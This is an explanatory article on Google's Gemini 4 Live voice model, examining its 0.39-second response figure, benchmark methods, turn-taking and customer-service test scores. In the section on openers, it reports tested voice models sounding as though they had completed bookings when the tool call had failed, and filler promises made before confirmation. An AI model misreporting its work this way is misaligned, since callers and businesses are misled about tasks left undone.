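# Gemini 4 Live: response speed, live vision and proactive video

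## What is Gemini 4 Live?

Gemini 4 Live is a model for spoken conversation in Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Google released it on 2 December 2026. A person talks to the model, with the option of sharing their camera or phone screen, and it answers aloud. Google uses it in its own products, including Search and the Gemini app (its chat assistant), and also sells access to developers, who build their own voice assistants with it.

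McNeal (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*, for the news site Android Authority, that the main improvement is speed. Google says the model starts to speak 0.39 seconds after a request. Earlier models could already take in live pictures, and in Search Gemini 4 Live now also shows text or graphics on the screen while it speaks. Developers can switch on a setting called proactive video, which lets the model watch a camera or screen and speak without being asked a question. In Google's announcement, *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, Li and Crew (2026) also cover a sibling model, Gemini 4 Live Translate, which translates speech as people talk.

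Gemini 4 Live replaces two models that were less than three months old. Ouyang and Jaganathan (2026) presented them on 15 September 2026 in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*. In its release notes for developers, Google recommended Gemini 3.8 Live for most voice assistants, because it holds a conversation "without reasoning delays", and the Extended Thinking version for requests that need more reasoning in the background. Only the Extended Thinking version had a thinking level, which sets how much the model reasons about a request. Gemini 4 Live also has this setting, so developers no longer have to choose a different model to get it.

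McNeal names only Gemini 3.8 Live as the model that Gemini 4 Live succeeds, but lists the Gemini app among the places where the new model is arriving. The app's spoken mode had run on the slower Extended Thinking version since September, according to *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* (Li, 2026). Gemini 4 Live therefore replaces that version, at least in the app.

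### The model, the features and the interface

Gemini 4 Live is a model, and Gemini Live is the feature that opens a spoken conversation in the Gemini app and on Google Home devices. Google keeps the feature's name when it changes the model. It moved Gemini Live to Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in March 2026 and to Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking in September, then began moving it to Gemini 4 Live in December. A review of "Gemini Live" from the summer of 2026 is therefore about an earlier model.

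Search Live, the equivalent feature in Google Search, once ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, according to TechRepublic's *Google Search Live Gets a Gemini Audio Upgrade for Smoother Replies*. It received Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at the same time as Gemini Live, according to Android Central's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is a massive boon*.

Developers use Gemini 4 Live through the Live API. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of commands through which one program uses another. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview*, a developer's app sends the Live API a continuous stream of audio, video or text and gets spoken responses back. For example, if a restaurant chain builds a telephone assistant on Gemini 4 Live, its callers talk to the model through the Live API rather than the Gemini Live feature.

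Google does not always distinguish between these names. It often calls the interface the "Gemini Live API", and *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe* (thorwebdev, 2026), a post for Google's developer team, calls the September releases "new Gemini Live models". The interface also includes at least one model that cannot converse, a transcription model that takes in speech and returns only text.

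### How a voice assistant handles one turn

A caller tells the restaurant's assistant "Book a table for Friday at eight, for", pauses to count the guests, and adds "four people". The assistant has to detect speech, judge when the caller has finished, work out the request, send it to the booking system, and reply aloud. When a model sends a request to other software, as it does here to the booking system, that is called a tool call.

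The older way to do this is to chain three programs together. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply out. Engineers call this a cascade. Google still sells parts for it, including a streaming transcription model, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live, and a speech synthesiser, Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS, which Google recommends for "real-time voice agent cascades".

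A chain has two weaknesses. First, each stage takes time. Engineers can overlap the stages, so that the synthesiser starts on the first sentence while the language model writes the second, but some of the delays still add up. Second, the language model receives only the transcript. If the recogniser turns "for four people" into "for people", no later stage can recover the number from the sound. The transcript also loses tone of voice, so a weary "great" looks the same as a delighted one.

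The alternative is a single model that takes in and produces sound. TechRepublic describes Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio this way, saying it generates the reply directly as audio instead of writing text and converting it. Because the model receives the sound itself, the way a person speaks can affect the answer. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* describes an optional setting, "affective dialog", that adapts the style of a reply to the speaker's expression and tone.

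The direct design gives developers less control, though. A chain produces a written reply before a spoken one, so a company can check or block the words before a caller hears them. The company can also replace a poor recogniser without changing the other parts. With a direct model, the developer has to request a transcript as an extra, and it comes with the speech instead of before it.

Some systems sit between the two. An older edition of Google's *Live API capabilities guide* divided the company's Live models into "native audio" and "half-cascade" types. A half-cascade model takes in sound directly but writes its answer as text, which a synthesiser then speaks. The model therefore receives the caller's tone of voice but can't control the tone of its own reply.

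Apps use the Live API in much the same way whatever the design. The app keeps a two-way connection open and sends raw audio at 16,000 two-byte samples a second, or about 32 kilobytes a second. It can also send camera images and text over the same connection. The reply arrives in chunks, and the app can play the first chunk while the model is still generating later ones, so an assistant can start speaking long before it has answered the question.

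Tool calls used to interrupt this flow. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live could not start its response until the booking system had replied, so the caller waited in silence. By default, Gemini 3.8 Live keeps talking while the tool call runs in the background. Developers can also choose what the model does when the result arrives mid-sentence: absorb it silently, hold it until it has stopped speaking, or break off to deal with it.

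### How the software knows that a speaker has finished

People signal the end of a turn in many ways, such as falling pitch, a finished sentence or a glance. The basic software technique, voice activity detection, is cruder. It classifies short slices of incoming sound as speech or not speech. When enough slices in a row contain no speech, the detector marks the turn as over and the model can answer.

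It is hard to choose how much silence is enough. If the restaurant's caller pauses to count the guests, a detector with a short wait will treat "Book a table for Friday at eight, for" as the whole request, and the assistant will start talking over the number. A longer wait will catch the number, but it delays every reply, even when the caller has clearly finished. If the detector needs half a second of silence, no reply can begin sooner than half a second after the last word, however fast the model is.

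Google leaves some of this choice to developers. The Live API runs the detection automatically unless a developer turns it off, and has separate sensitivity settings for the start and end of speech. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* lists low sensitivity for the start and high sensitivity for the end as the defaults for one earlier model. These settings make the detector less likely to treat a noise as the start of a request, but more likely to treat a pause as the end of one. They suit a person who asks short questions in a noisy room, but suit our caller poorly.

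If a developer turns off automatic detection, the app has to mark when speech starts and ends, for instance with a button that the user holds down while talking. Google added a mixed option, "Hybrid VAD", in August 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation. With this option, Google's servers still detect when speech starts, and the option's name suggests that the app can take over detecting when it ends.

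Muting the microphone stops the audio stream, so there is no silence to measure. Google tells developers to signal that the audio has ended if the pause lasts more than a second, so that the server processes any sound it is still holding.

### What happens when the user interrupts

The same detector keeps running while the assistant talks, so a caller can interrupt. For example, if the assistant is confirming a table for four and the caller cuts in with "sorry, five", Google says the server cancels the reply and discards whatever it has not yet sent. The server also notifies the app, which has to stop playback and clear any sound left in its queue. Otherwise, the caller keeps hearing the cancelled reply.

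The record of the conversation keeps the speech the server had already sent, even if the caller has not heard all of it. An app can hold a few seconds of unplayed speech in its queue, so the record can include words that were never played, and the model may continue as though the caller had heard them.

When the user interrupts, the server also discards any pending tool calls and sends the app a list of them. But the restaurant's system may have reserved the table for four before that list arrived. Discarding the call does not cancel the reservation, so the developer has to write code that does.

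It can also be unclear what counts as an interruption, since a murmured "mm-hm" and a television in the next room are both speech. Google's proactive audio setting partly addresses this by letting the model stay silent when what it hears is not relevant. Proactive video, despite the similar name, lets the model speak when nobody has spoken.

### What Google has disclosed about the design

Google documents the direct design for its recent Live models. Its release notes describe Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and both September models as "audio-to-audio", thorwebdev calls the September pair "native speech-to-speech", and Google Cloud lists "native audio" among the features of Gemini 3.8 Live. These labels describe only the input and output. The model may well generate some text for itself in between, since developers can ask for written summaries of the Extended Thinking version's reasoning.

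Gemini 4 Live very probably follows the same design. One small piece of evidence is that the file name of the picture at the top of Google's announcement begins with "A2A", the company's abbreviation for audio-to-audio. TrustList, a software directory, has an entry titled *Gemini 4 Live* that summarises Google's model card (the technical summary that a developer publishes with a model) and warns that its facts have not yet been independently verified. According to the entry, the model takes in audio, images, video and text, returns audio and text, and can hold up to 128,000 tokens, the small units into which a model divides its input, in one conversation.

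TrustList also reports that Gemini 4 Live builds mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, with some abilities from Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) had announced that fast, inexpensive model three weeks earlier. If TrustList is right, the "4" in Gemini 4 Live is slightly misleading, since Google first released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

Neither McNeal nor TrustList gives the model's size, explains how it represents sound, reports whether Google changed how it detects the end of speech, or explains where the extra speed comes from. A smaller network, faster servers, or a detector that waits less time after the last word would each shorten the delay. The first two would help a caller who pauses to count heads, but the third would make the model more likely to interrupt.

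## What does the 0.39-second figure measure, and when does the real answer come?

The 0.39-second figure measures time to first audio, the delay between a spoken request and the first sound of the reply. Any speech counts as the first sound. If the restaurant's assistant starts with "Let me check that for you", the measurement ends at "Let", before the caller knows whether there is a table. At the launch, the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) noted in *谷歌发布两款Gemini 4语音模型，实时翻译起播缩至不到 2 秒* (2026) that the figure measures how soon the model starts to talk, and does not mean that it can finish a task in 0.39 seconds.

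### What the test timed

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, lists Gemini 4 Live at 0.39 seconds on its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. The company's *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* defines this figure as the average time a model takes to generate its first piece of audio, across all the questions in a test called Big Bench Audio.

Big Bench Audio consists of 1,000 recorded reasoning puzzles, which Artificial Analysis made with 23 synthetic voices. In a quarter of them, the speaker lists some possessions and asks the model to count, say, the fruit. In the rest, the model has to decide whether an argument is valid, whether a walker who follows some directions ends up back at the start, or whether the last person in a chain of accusations is telling the truth.

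In some ways this test is easier than answering a restaurant's phone, because the synthetic voice doesn't pause mid-sentence and the model doesn't have to check a booking system. But the puzzles need more reasoning than "What time do you close?", so a model that reasons before speaking will start answering later in this test than in most conversations.

Artificial Analysis labels its entry "Gemini 4 Live (High)", which means it ran the test at a high thinking level. It lists no result for a lower level, so the leaderboard doesn't show whether the model would start responding sooner with less reasoning.

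An average of 0.39 seconds can also include some long waits. A model would have that average if it started after 0.3 seconds on 95 questions out of 100 and after 2.1 seconds on the other five. Artificial Analysis doesn't publish the spread. LLM Reference's glossary entry *TTFA* describes the company's figure as a median, which a few slow answers would barely affect, but Artificial Analysis itself calls it an "average".

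Sources disagree about when the clock starts. LLM Reference says it starts when the user stops speaking, while 凤凰网 says it starts when the model receives the request. Between those moments, the audio has to cross the network, and the server may wait through some silence before treating the turn as over. A test program can avoid that wait by signalling the server as soon as the recording ends. Artificial Analysis does not say whether its test does this.

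The fastest model in the test, Raon SpeechChat, starts after 0.04 seconds, which leaves almost no time for a detector to confirm that the speaker has stopped. Either the test skips the detector, at least for that model, or Raon SpeechChat starts talking before the question is over. The 0.39 seconds may therefore leave out a delay that every real caller experiences.

### Did Google run its own test?

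The news report *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live With Faster Voice Responses and Live Translation* (Levytam, 2026) says that the model starts speaking in 0.39 seconds in Google's tests, as does 凤凰网. If Google and Artificial Analysis both timed the model, their results matched to a hundredth of a second.

Google more likely quoted Artificial Analysis, which had already listed Gemini 3.8 Live at 1.18 seconds by 16 November, more than two weeks before the launch. That number fits Google's comparison between the two models. Google's earlier *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live model evaluation* also says that Artificial Analysis ran Big Bench Audio for Google.

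Until Google publishes its method, the two matching speed figures are best treated as one measurement, not as independent confirmation. Google may have run the test itself, since anyone can download Big Bench Audio, and Google did run its own speed test of the translation model it released the same day. Google's score for Gemini 4 Live on τ-Voice 2.0, a test of simulated customer-service calls, also differs from the one Artificial Analysis published, so not every number in the announcement came from Artificial Analysis.

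### Is it really three times faster?

McNeal quotes Google as saying that the new model cuts time to first audio "by over 3x" compared with Gemini 3.8 Live. Artificial Analysis measured 1.18 seconds for the older model, just above the 1.17 seconds that is three times 0.39. Because the 0.39 and 1.18 figures are rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere between about 2.97 and 3.08.

People who use the Gemini app should see a slightly larger improvement, because the app had been running on Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, which took 1.35 seconds, about 3.5 times as long as Gemini 4 Live. The new model is 0.79 seconds faster than the standard version and 0.96 seconds faster than Extended Thinking.

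These were the times on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 December 2026, for Google's models and a selection of rivals:

| Model | Time to first audio |
|---|---|
| Raon SpeechChat | 0.04 s |
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 0.39 s |
| Deepslate Opal | 0.44 s |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Max | 0.57 s |
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 0.80 s |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 0.81 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 1.18 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 High | 1.21 s |
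| GPT-Live-1 (Sol, low) | 1.24 s |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 1.34 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 1.35 s |
| StepAudio 3 Realtime | 8.83 s |

Gemini 4 Live is the second fastest model on the leaderboard. The only faster one, Raon SpeechChat, is much weaker. It answered 57.5% of the puzzles correctly, on a test where three-quarters of the questions have only two possible answers. After Gemini 4 Live, the fastest model that also does well on the puzzles is Eleven Realtime v1 Max, which takes 0.18 seconds longer. StepAudio 3 Realtime answered 99.7% correctly but made the listener wait almost nine seconds.

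Small differences in this table may not last. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 (High) at 2.33 seconds, and by December its time was 1.14 seconds. OpenAI may have sped up its service, or the testers may have changed something. A similar change could easily erase the 0.05-second difference between Gemini 4 Live and Deepslate Opal, but it would take a much larger one to close the gap with OpenAI's models.

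### What a phone user waits for

When someone talks to an assistant on a phone, the model accounts for only part of the wait. The sound has to travel to Google's computers, and the server has to detect enough silence after the last word to treat the person as finished. The model then generates the start of a reply, which travels back to the phone, and the phone buffers a little of it before playing it.

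Sound crosses the internet in small packets that arrive at uneven intervals. The voice would stutter if the phone played each packet on arrival, so the phone first collects a short reserve in a buffer. A longer reserve makes speech smoother but delays its start. Telephone calls can add more delay, because equipment along the way may have to convert the sound from one compression format to another. Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* lists both buffering and conversion as sources of delay, and calls the voice network one of the most variable parts of the total delay. Twilio sells telephone services to developers, so it knows these networks well but also has a product to promote.

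A poor connection can add more delay than a newer model removes. Agora (2026), which sells software for live audio, tested OpenAI's GPT-Live on a real phone by playing recorded speech to it through an artificial mouth. When the testers made the network drop packets, GPT-Live took 314 milliseconds longer to respond. The previous generation of ChatGPT's voice mode took 2.4 seconds longer under the same conditions, three times as much as Gemini 4 Live saves over Gemini 3.8 Live. Nobody has yet published a comparable phone test of Gemini 4 Live.

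The 0.39 seconds certainly includes the model's processing time. It probably also includes some network time, because Artificial Analysis has to reach Google's model over the internet, though it might subtract that time or run its test from a nearby data centre. Some testers time the network round trip separately, as LiveKit's *Benchmarks* does, so that a distant server doesn't make a model look slow. It is unknown whether the 0.39 seconds includes end-of-speech detection. It can't include delays from a phone's microphone, buffer or loudspeaker, because the test uses recorded files and no phone.

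### How the delay compares with human conversation

People answer each other faster than this. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) timed replies to yes-or-no questions in recordings of informal conversation in ten languages. The average gap between question and reply was about 0.2 seconds. Japanese speakers averaged almost no gap, and Danish speakers averaged nearly half a second.

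At 0.39 seconds, Gemini 4 Live takes about twice as long to respond as the average person, but is still within the range of the ten languages. Gemini 3.8 Live, at 1.18 seconds, was far outside it. The comparison makes the models look somewhat faster than they are, because Stivers and colleagues timed the whole gap a listener would hear, whereas the 0.39 seconds leaves out at least the phone's share of the delay and perhaps the wait for silence.

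A speaker needs at least 0.6 seconds to prepare even a single word, according to *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015). To reply after 0.2 seconds, a person must therefore start preparing while the other person is still talking and predict when they will stop. An assistant that waits for silence starts preparing its reply later than a person would.

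A long gap can also change what a reply seems to mean. Stivers and colleagues found that people confirm faster than they disconfirm, and that real answers come faster than replies such as "I don't know". A listener may therefore hear a pause as the start of a refusal. If a caller asks for a table and hears nothing for a second and a half, they may start to suggest another day before the assistant replies.

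### How the model can start before it has an answer

Reasoning takes time, so it is surprising that a model can start to answer a logic puzzle after 0.39 seconds at a high thinking level. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, Gemini 3 models by default adjust how much they think to suit the request. 凤凰网 reports that developers can set Gemini 4 Live's thinking level to favour quick responses in simple conversations or to let the model spend longer on complex tasks.

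In older voice models, the extra reasoning came before the first word, and users heard it as silence. Artificial Analysis tested several models with little or no thinking and again with more:

| Model | Less thinking | More thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio Dialog | 0.63 s | 3.87 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0.96 s | 2.99 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 Mini | 0.85 s | 4.28 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 0.97 s | 1.21 s |
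| GPT-Realtime-2 | 1.12 s | 1.14 s |

More thinking raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's share of correct answers from 71.3% to 96.6% but made the listener wait two more seconds. Developers had to decide whether the added accuracy was worth the delay. OpenAI set GPT-Realtime-2's thinking level to low by default to keep conversations quick, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

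The last row of the table is different. More thinking raised GPT-Realtime-2's accuracy from 71.8% to 96.6% but delayed its first sound by only 0.02 seconds. The most likely explanation is that the model now starts talking before it has finished reasoning. If so, its first words can't depend on the answer, so they have to suit almost any answer.

Second-hand accounts of the launch say Artificial Analysis found that 95% of Gemini 4 Live's answers began with an opener, such as "Let me...". The company doesn't give this number on its leaderboard or in its methodology, so the exact percentage needs confirmation. A high percentage is plausible, though, because Gemini 4 Live solved 98.3% of the puzzles, and it probably couldn't have counted a long list of fruit or worked out who was lying in a chain of claims in 0.39 seconds.

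If the percentage is right, the 0.39 seconds mostly measures how quickly the model starts an opening phrase such as "Let me". Gemini 4 Live would still acknowledge a request sooner than its predecessor, which is useful, but it might not answer any sooner. Checking this would require timing the first word that carries part of the answer, and Artificial Analysis does not report that time.

LiveKit comes closer to measuring when the real answer arrives, because it records the time to the first complete sentence as well as to the first token. It warns that the sentence can arrive much later than the token when a model opens with a short fragment. But the first complete sentence may still contain nothing useful, as with "Let me work through this."

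Google has designed its recent models to talk while they work. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue*, a product page from before the December launch, says that Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking "narrates its progress in real time". For example, the model might count the fruit aloud. This is more informative than an opener, because the listener can follow the reasoning and object if it goes wrong.

The same approach works for tool calls, which have run in the background by default since Gemini 3.8 Live. While the booking system works, the restaurant's assistant can acknowledge the request and ask whether anyone has an allergy, then report the result when it arrives. The Live API's older, cascaded design already had background calls, which Google announced in *Gemini API I/O updates*. Gemini 4 Live presumably handles tool calls as Gemini 3.8 Live does.

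*One model talks another one thinks*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes how OpenAI's GPT-Live pairs a model that holds the conversation with a second one that reasons in the background. In Artificial Analysis's tests on customer-service calls, the talking model is instructed to hand reasoning and tool calls to the second. Google has not said whether Gemini 4 Live divides the work in a similar way. Using a background reasoner doesn't guarantee a quick start, since GPT-Live-1 takes more than three times as long as Gemini 4 Live to make its first sound.

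### One booking, second by second

To add up these delays, suppose the caller asks the restaurant's assistant for a table for four on Friday at eight. The timeline starts when the caller finishes the last word. Only the 0.39 seconds comes from a test. The other times are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a good connection and an ordinary booking system.

| Time | Event | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
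| 0.55 s | The server treats the turn as over | 0.05 s for the sound to arrive, then 0.50 s of silence |
| 0.94 s | The model generates its first sound | The tested 0.39 s covers only the model |
| 1.00 s | The model sends the tool call | It does so just after it starts to speak |
| 1.09 s | **First sound:** the caller hears "Let me check that for you" | 0.05 s for the return trip and 0.10 s in the buffer |
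| 2.29 s | The opener ends | The phrase lasts 1.20 s |
| 3.00 s | **Finished task:** the booking system reserves the table | It takes 2.00 s |
| 3.55 s | **First useful word:** the caller hears "Booked, for four people on Friday at eight" | 0.40 s to turn the result into speech, then 0.15 s for delivery |

The caller hears a voice after about one second but learns nothing about the table for another two and a half seconds. By then the task is finished, so the caller is only waiting to hear the result. The opener and the confirmation are also separated by 1.26 seconds of silence, which the assistant could fill with a question about allergies.

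If the 0.39 seconds already includes the network delay and the wait for silence, every event after the first row happens 0.60 seconds earlier, so the caller hears the opener after 0.49 seconds and the confirmation after 2.95 seconds.

With Gemini 3.8 Live instead of Gemini 4 Live, the caller would hear the first sound at 1.88 seconds rather than 1.09. The timing of the confirmation depends on when the model sends its tool call. If both models send it at the same moment, the caller hears "Booked" at 3.55 seconds either way, and the faster model only shortens the first silence. If Gemini 3.8 Live also sends its call 0.79 seconds later, the caller hears "Booked" at 4.34 seconds. Neither Google nor Artificial Analysis has published the time to first tool call, which would be at least as useful to a business as the time to first audio.

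A model can also start speaking sooner while its later words fall further behind. According to GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026), Google's own test of Gemini 4 Live Translate found that the first translated sound came after 1.83 seconds, compared with 3.20 for the previous model. But later words started an average of 4.81 seconds after the speaker had finished the original word, up from 4.00.

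### Do openers make the wait feel shorter?

An experiment with a talking robot suggests that fillers can help. In *How Quickly Should Communication Robots Respond?*, Shiwa, Kanda, Imai and colleagues (2008) first varied how long the robot took to reply. People preferred a delay of about one second, even to an immediate reply. The researchers then had the robot say "etto", a Japanese equivalent of "well...", when it needed longer, and this softened people's impression of a long delay.

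The study supports using openers for slow answers, but not for every answer. It also casts doubt on whether cutting a delay from 1.18 seconds to 0.39 makes much difference to people, since participants were happiest with a delay of around one second. But their expectations of a laboratory robot in 2008 may not carry over to a phone assistant in 2026, and the extra delays on a phone would push 1.18 seconds well past the delay they preferred.

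In a more recent test, paid participants talk to two unnamed voice models and choose the one they prefer. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) reports that their preference for a model generally rises as its time to first audio falls. In the August results, the low-thinking version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live led with a rating of 1,046 and a time to first audio of 0.96 seconds, while Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus was rated 699 and took 1.54 seconds.

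This is only a correlation, and there are large exceptions. The high-thinking version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live came second, with a rating of 1,014, even though it takes 2.99 seconds to start responding to the puzzles. Participants may never have had to wait that long, because they ordered pizza and asked about swimming-pool hours, which needs much less thought than a logic puzzle.

Gemini 4 Live is an exception. It starts three times as fast as Gemini 3.8 Live, but its preference rating on the December leaderboard is 949, compared with 1,063 for the older model. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would choose the new model over the old one in about a third of direct comparisons. The ratings don't show why. The two models differ in more than speed, and a listener could dislike the voice, the length of the answers or a habit of starting them with "Let me".

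The best argument for openers is that silence can make a request fail. A caller who hears nothing may say "Hello?" or repeat themselves, and the server may treat this as an interruption and drop the booking request. With an opener, the caller knows that the assistant has heard something and that they should wait. People do this for each other too. Clark and Fox Tree (2002) argued in *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* that speakers use "uh" to announce a short delay and "um" to announce a longer one.

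But an opener takes time to say. If someone asks when the restaurant closes and the model could answer almost at once, saying "Let me check that for you" first delays "ten o'clock" by 1.2 seconds. Many answers would be delayed this way unless the model uses openers far less often in ordinary conversation than on puzzles, where they begin 95% of its answers.

Openers can also mislead. "I'll book that for you" sounds like a promise, but the model may say it before it has confirmed that a table is available. If the caller hangs up then, they may turn up on Friday without a reservation. "Let me check" is safer because it promises only an attempt. In its August test, Artificial Analysis found that some conversations sounded as though the model had completed the task when the necessary tool call had failed. The most popular model in that test completed only 74.6% of its tasks.

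A developer could instruct the model to use an opener only when it needs to consult another system. This should work well for questions about opening hours. For harder questions, the caller would again hear silence during the model's thinking time.

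## Does the faster model also answer well?

Gemini 4 Live answers well on difficult tasks. In simulated customer-service calls, it succeeded much more often than Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, the model it replaced in the Gemini app. But in a blind test, people rated it only slightly higher than Extended Thinking and well below the standard Gemini 3.8 Live.

### How τ-Voice 2.0 works

τ-Voice tests whether a voice model can do the work of a customer-service agent (τ is the Greek letter tau). Its designer, Sierra, sells AI customer-service agents to businesses. According to Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, earlier audio tests measured conversational manners, such as whether a model gives way politely, but rarely checked whether it solved the caller's problem. Other tests did check this, but only in typed conversations.

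Artificial Analysis runs version 2.0, whose 150 tasks are split equally between an airline, a retailer and a telephone company. The model receives instructions and tools for working with the company's records. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 plays the customer, writing each line for a speech synthesiser to speak in one of two voices. A call can last up to 40 minutes.

Suppose the customer wants to move a flight. The model has to find the booking, check that the airline's rules allow the change, and then change the booking. After the call, software compares the airline's database with the correct final state. If the model booked the wrong day, it fails the task, even if the conversation was pleasant. For some tasks, the test also checks which actions the model took or what it told the caller.

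Some tasks are hard because the agent can't do everything itself. In the telephone-company part of an earlier, text-only version of the test, the customer also had tools, so the agent had to talk them through some of the steps. *DuplexWorld* (2026), which introduces a rival voice test, reports that success rates fell by 18 to 25 percentage points when agents had to guide a user instead of acting alone.

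Artificial Analysis runs every task three times and publishes the average success rate. The average doesn't show whether a model with an 80% success rate always fails the same fifth of the tasks or fails at random. If it fails at random, it would get a given task right three times in a row only about half the time. A business would find random failures harder to plan for, because it couldn't tell in advance which requests to send to a person.

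### How large is the improvement?

Gemini 4 Live scores 79.6% on τ-Voice 2.0 at a high thinking level, compared with 65.1% for Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking. That is a gain of 14.5 percentage points, or 22% more tasks completed. McNeal calls it "about a 14% improvement", which confuses percentage points with percent. The share of failed calls fell by about two-fifths, from 34.9% to 20.4%.

Artificial Analysis' summary table lists Gemini 4 Live at 75.0%, compared with Google's 79.6%, but the 75.0% almost certainly comes from version 1.0 of the test. The older models' scores in that column were the same in Artificial Analysis' mid-November table, before the company's charts switched to version 2.0.

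The company's overall index supports the same conclusion. It averages four results: τ-Voice, the spoken puzzles of Big Bench Audio, and the preference and task scores from the test with real people. Gemini 4 Live's index is 84.7, which matches the formula's result with 79.6%; with 75.0%, it would be 83.6. Google and Artificial Analysis therefore seem to agree on the version 2.0 score, and Google may have just quoted Artificial Analysis's figure.

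The size of Gemini 4 Live's lead over Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking depends on the benchmark version. The lead is 14.5 points on version 2.0 but 6.4 points on version 1.0, where the older model scored 68.6%. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not comparable, and it isn't clear which version better predicts success with real customers.

Voice models have improved quickly on both measures. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) introduced the original test in March. At that time, the best voice agent completed 51% of the tasks with clear audio and 38% with background noise and varied accents, while OpenAI's GPT-5, working in text, completed 85%. Gemini 4 Live scored 75.0% when Artificial Analysis ran the original test, which closes much of the gap between voice and text, although the two groups did not test under identical conditions.

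### Do the speed and the score come from the same setting?

The faster model also appears to answer well. Artificial Analysis has only one entry for Gemini 4 Live, at the high thinking level. That entry includes the 0.39-second time, and its index matches the 79.6% score, so Google's speed and accuracy figures come from the same setting.

But the 0.39-second response time was measured on the spoken puzzles, not the τ-Voice calls. Artificial Analysis has not published Gemini 4 Live's response time during those calls, so callers may have waited much longer. There is also no published time or score for a lower thinking level, so a developer who lowers the level to save time or money can't tell how many more calls would fail.

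### What do people prefer?

Artificial Analysis' Speech Agent Arena tests models with real people. The *Speech Agent Arena Overview* describes a round in which the participant calls a dental clinic as a new patient. They must ask for Tuesday at 9:30, accept the earliest available morning if that time is taken, and have the receptionist read the booking back. They make the same call to two unnamed models, then pick one, with no option of a tie.

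The Arena has 35 such scenarios. Fifteen require tool calls, as the dental booking does, and in the other 20 the model only has to answer from its instructions. The company turns the choices into Elo ratings, in which the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one would beat the other. It fixes the rating of OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 at 1,000.

Gemini 4 Live has a rating of 949, compared with 927 for Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking. The 22-point difference means that people would choose the new model in about 53% of direct comparisons. According to second-hand accounts of the launch, it ranks 19th in the Arena. It is 16th of the 25 rated models on the company's main leaderboard, which omits the cascaded systems that the Arena also ranks.

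Even that small lead may be due to chance. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* gave most models a 95% confidence interval of ±27 to ±30 points, and about ±40 for models with fewer votes. At ±30 points, Gemini 4 Live's range of 919 to 979 would overlap with its predecessor's range of 897 to 957. The predecessor's rating also fell by 39 points between mid-November and 6 December, which is more than the gap between the two models.

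The 114-point gap with the standard Gemini 3.8 Live is harder to dismiss, because the two ranges would not overlap even if each score had a margin of error of 40 points.

### How can a model gain on tasks but not in preference?

A model's τ-Voice score depends mostly on the state of the database at the end of a call, whereas Arena participants judge the conversation. Artificial Analysis reviewed Arena conversations and found that the models people liked tended to respond quickly, sound natural and produce few odd noises. A pleasant voice does not raise a model's τ-Voice score, and *DuplexWorld*'s comparison of voice tests does not list naturalness among the things τ-Voice measures.

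Gemini 4 Live's main strength, using tools, also matters less in the Arena. Twenty of the 35 scenarios have no tools, and the tasks in the other 15 are short. Gemini 3.8 Live completes 94.6% of those tasks, although it completed only 30.1% on the older version of τ-Voice. Gemini 4 Live completes 90.8%. Since most models can complete these tasks, people will choose between the models on other grounds.

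This explains why Gemini 4 Live gained little, but not why people prefer Gemini 3.8 Live by such a wide margin. Models that reason more may be more tiresome to listen to. Google's two newest reasoning models both rate more than 100 points below Gemini 3.8 Live. But OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 rates slightly higher at its high thinking level than at its minimal one, so reasoning doesn't necessarily put people off. Artificial Analysis asks participants diagnostic questions after each round, and their answers about Gemini 4 Live would help explain why they prefer Gemini 3.8 Live.

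The right model for a business depends on the calls it receives. An airline whose customers need complicated changes has good reason to use Gemini 4 Live. The restaurant in our example mostly takes simple bookings, and it might do just as well with Gemini 3.8 Live, which people like more. The older model also cost much less to run in Artificial Analysis' test, at $0.84 per hour of incoming speech compared with $4.15 for Gemini 4 Live.

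### How does it compare with rivals?

Gemini 4 Live has the fourth-highest overall index on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The table shows its two predecessors and the models ranked near it, as of 6 December 2026. The τ-Voice scores are from version 1.0.

| Model | Overall index | τ-Voice 1.0 | Spoken puzzles | Arena tasks | Arena preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 90.1 | 82.8% | 99.5% | 93.0% | 1,051 |
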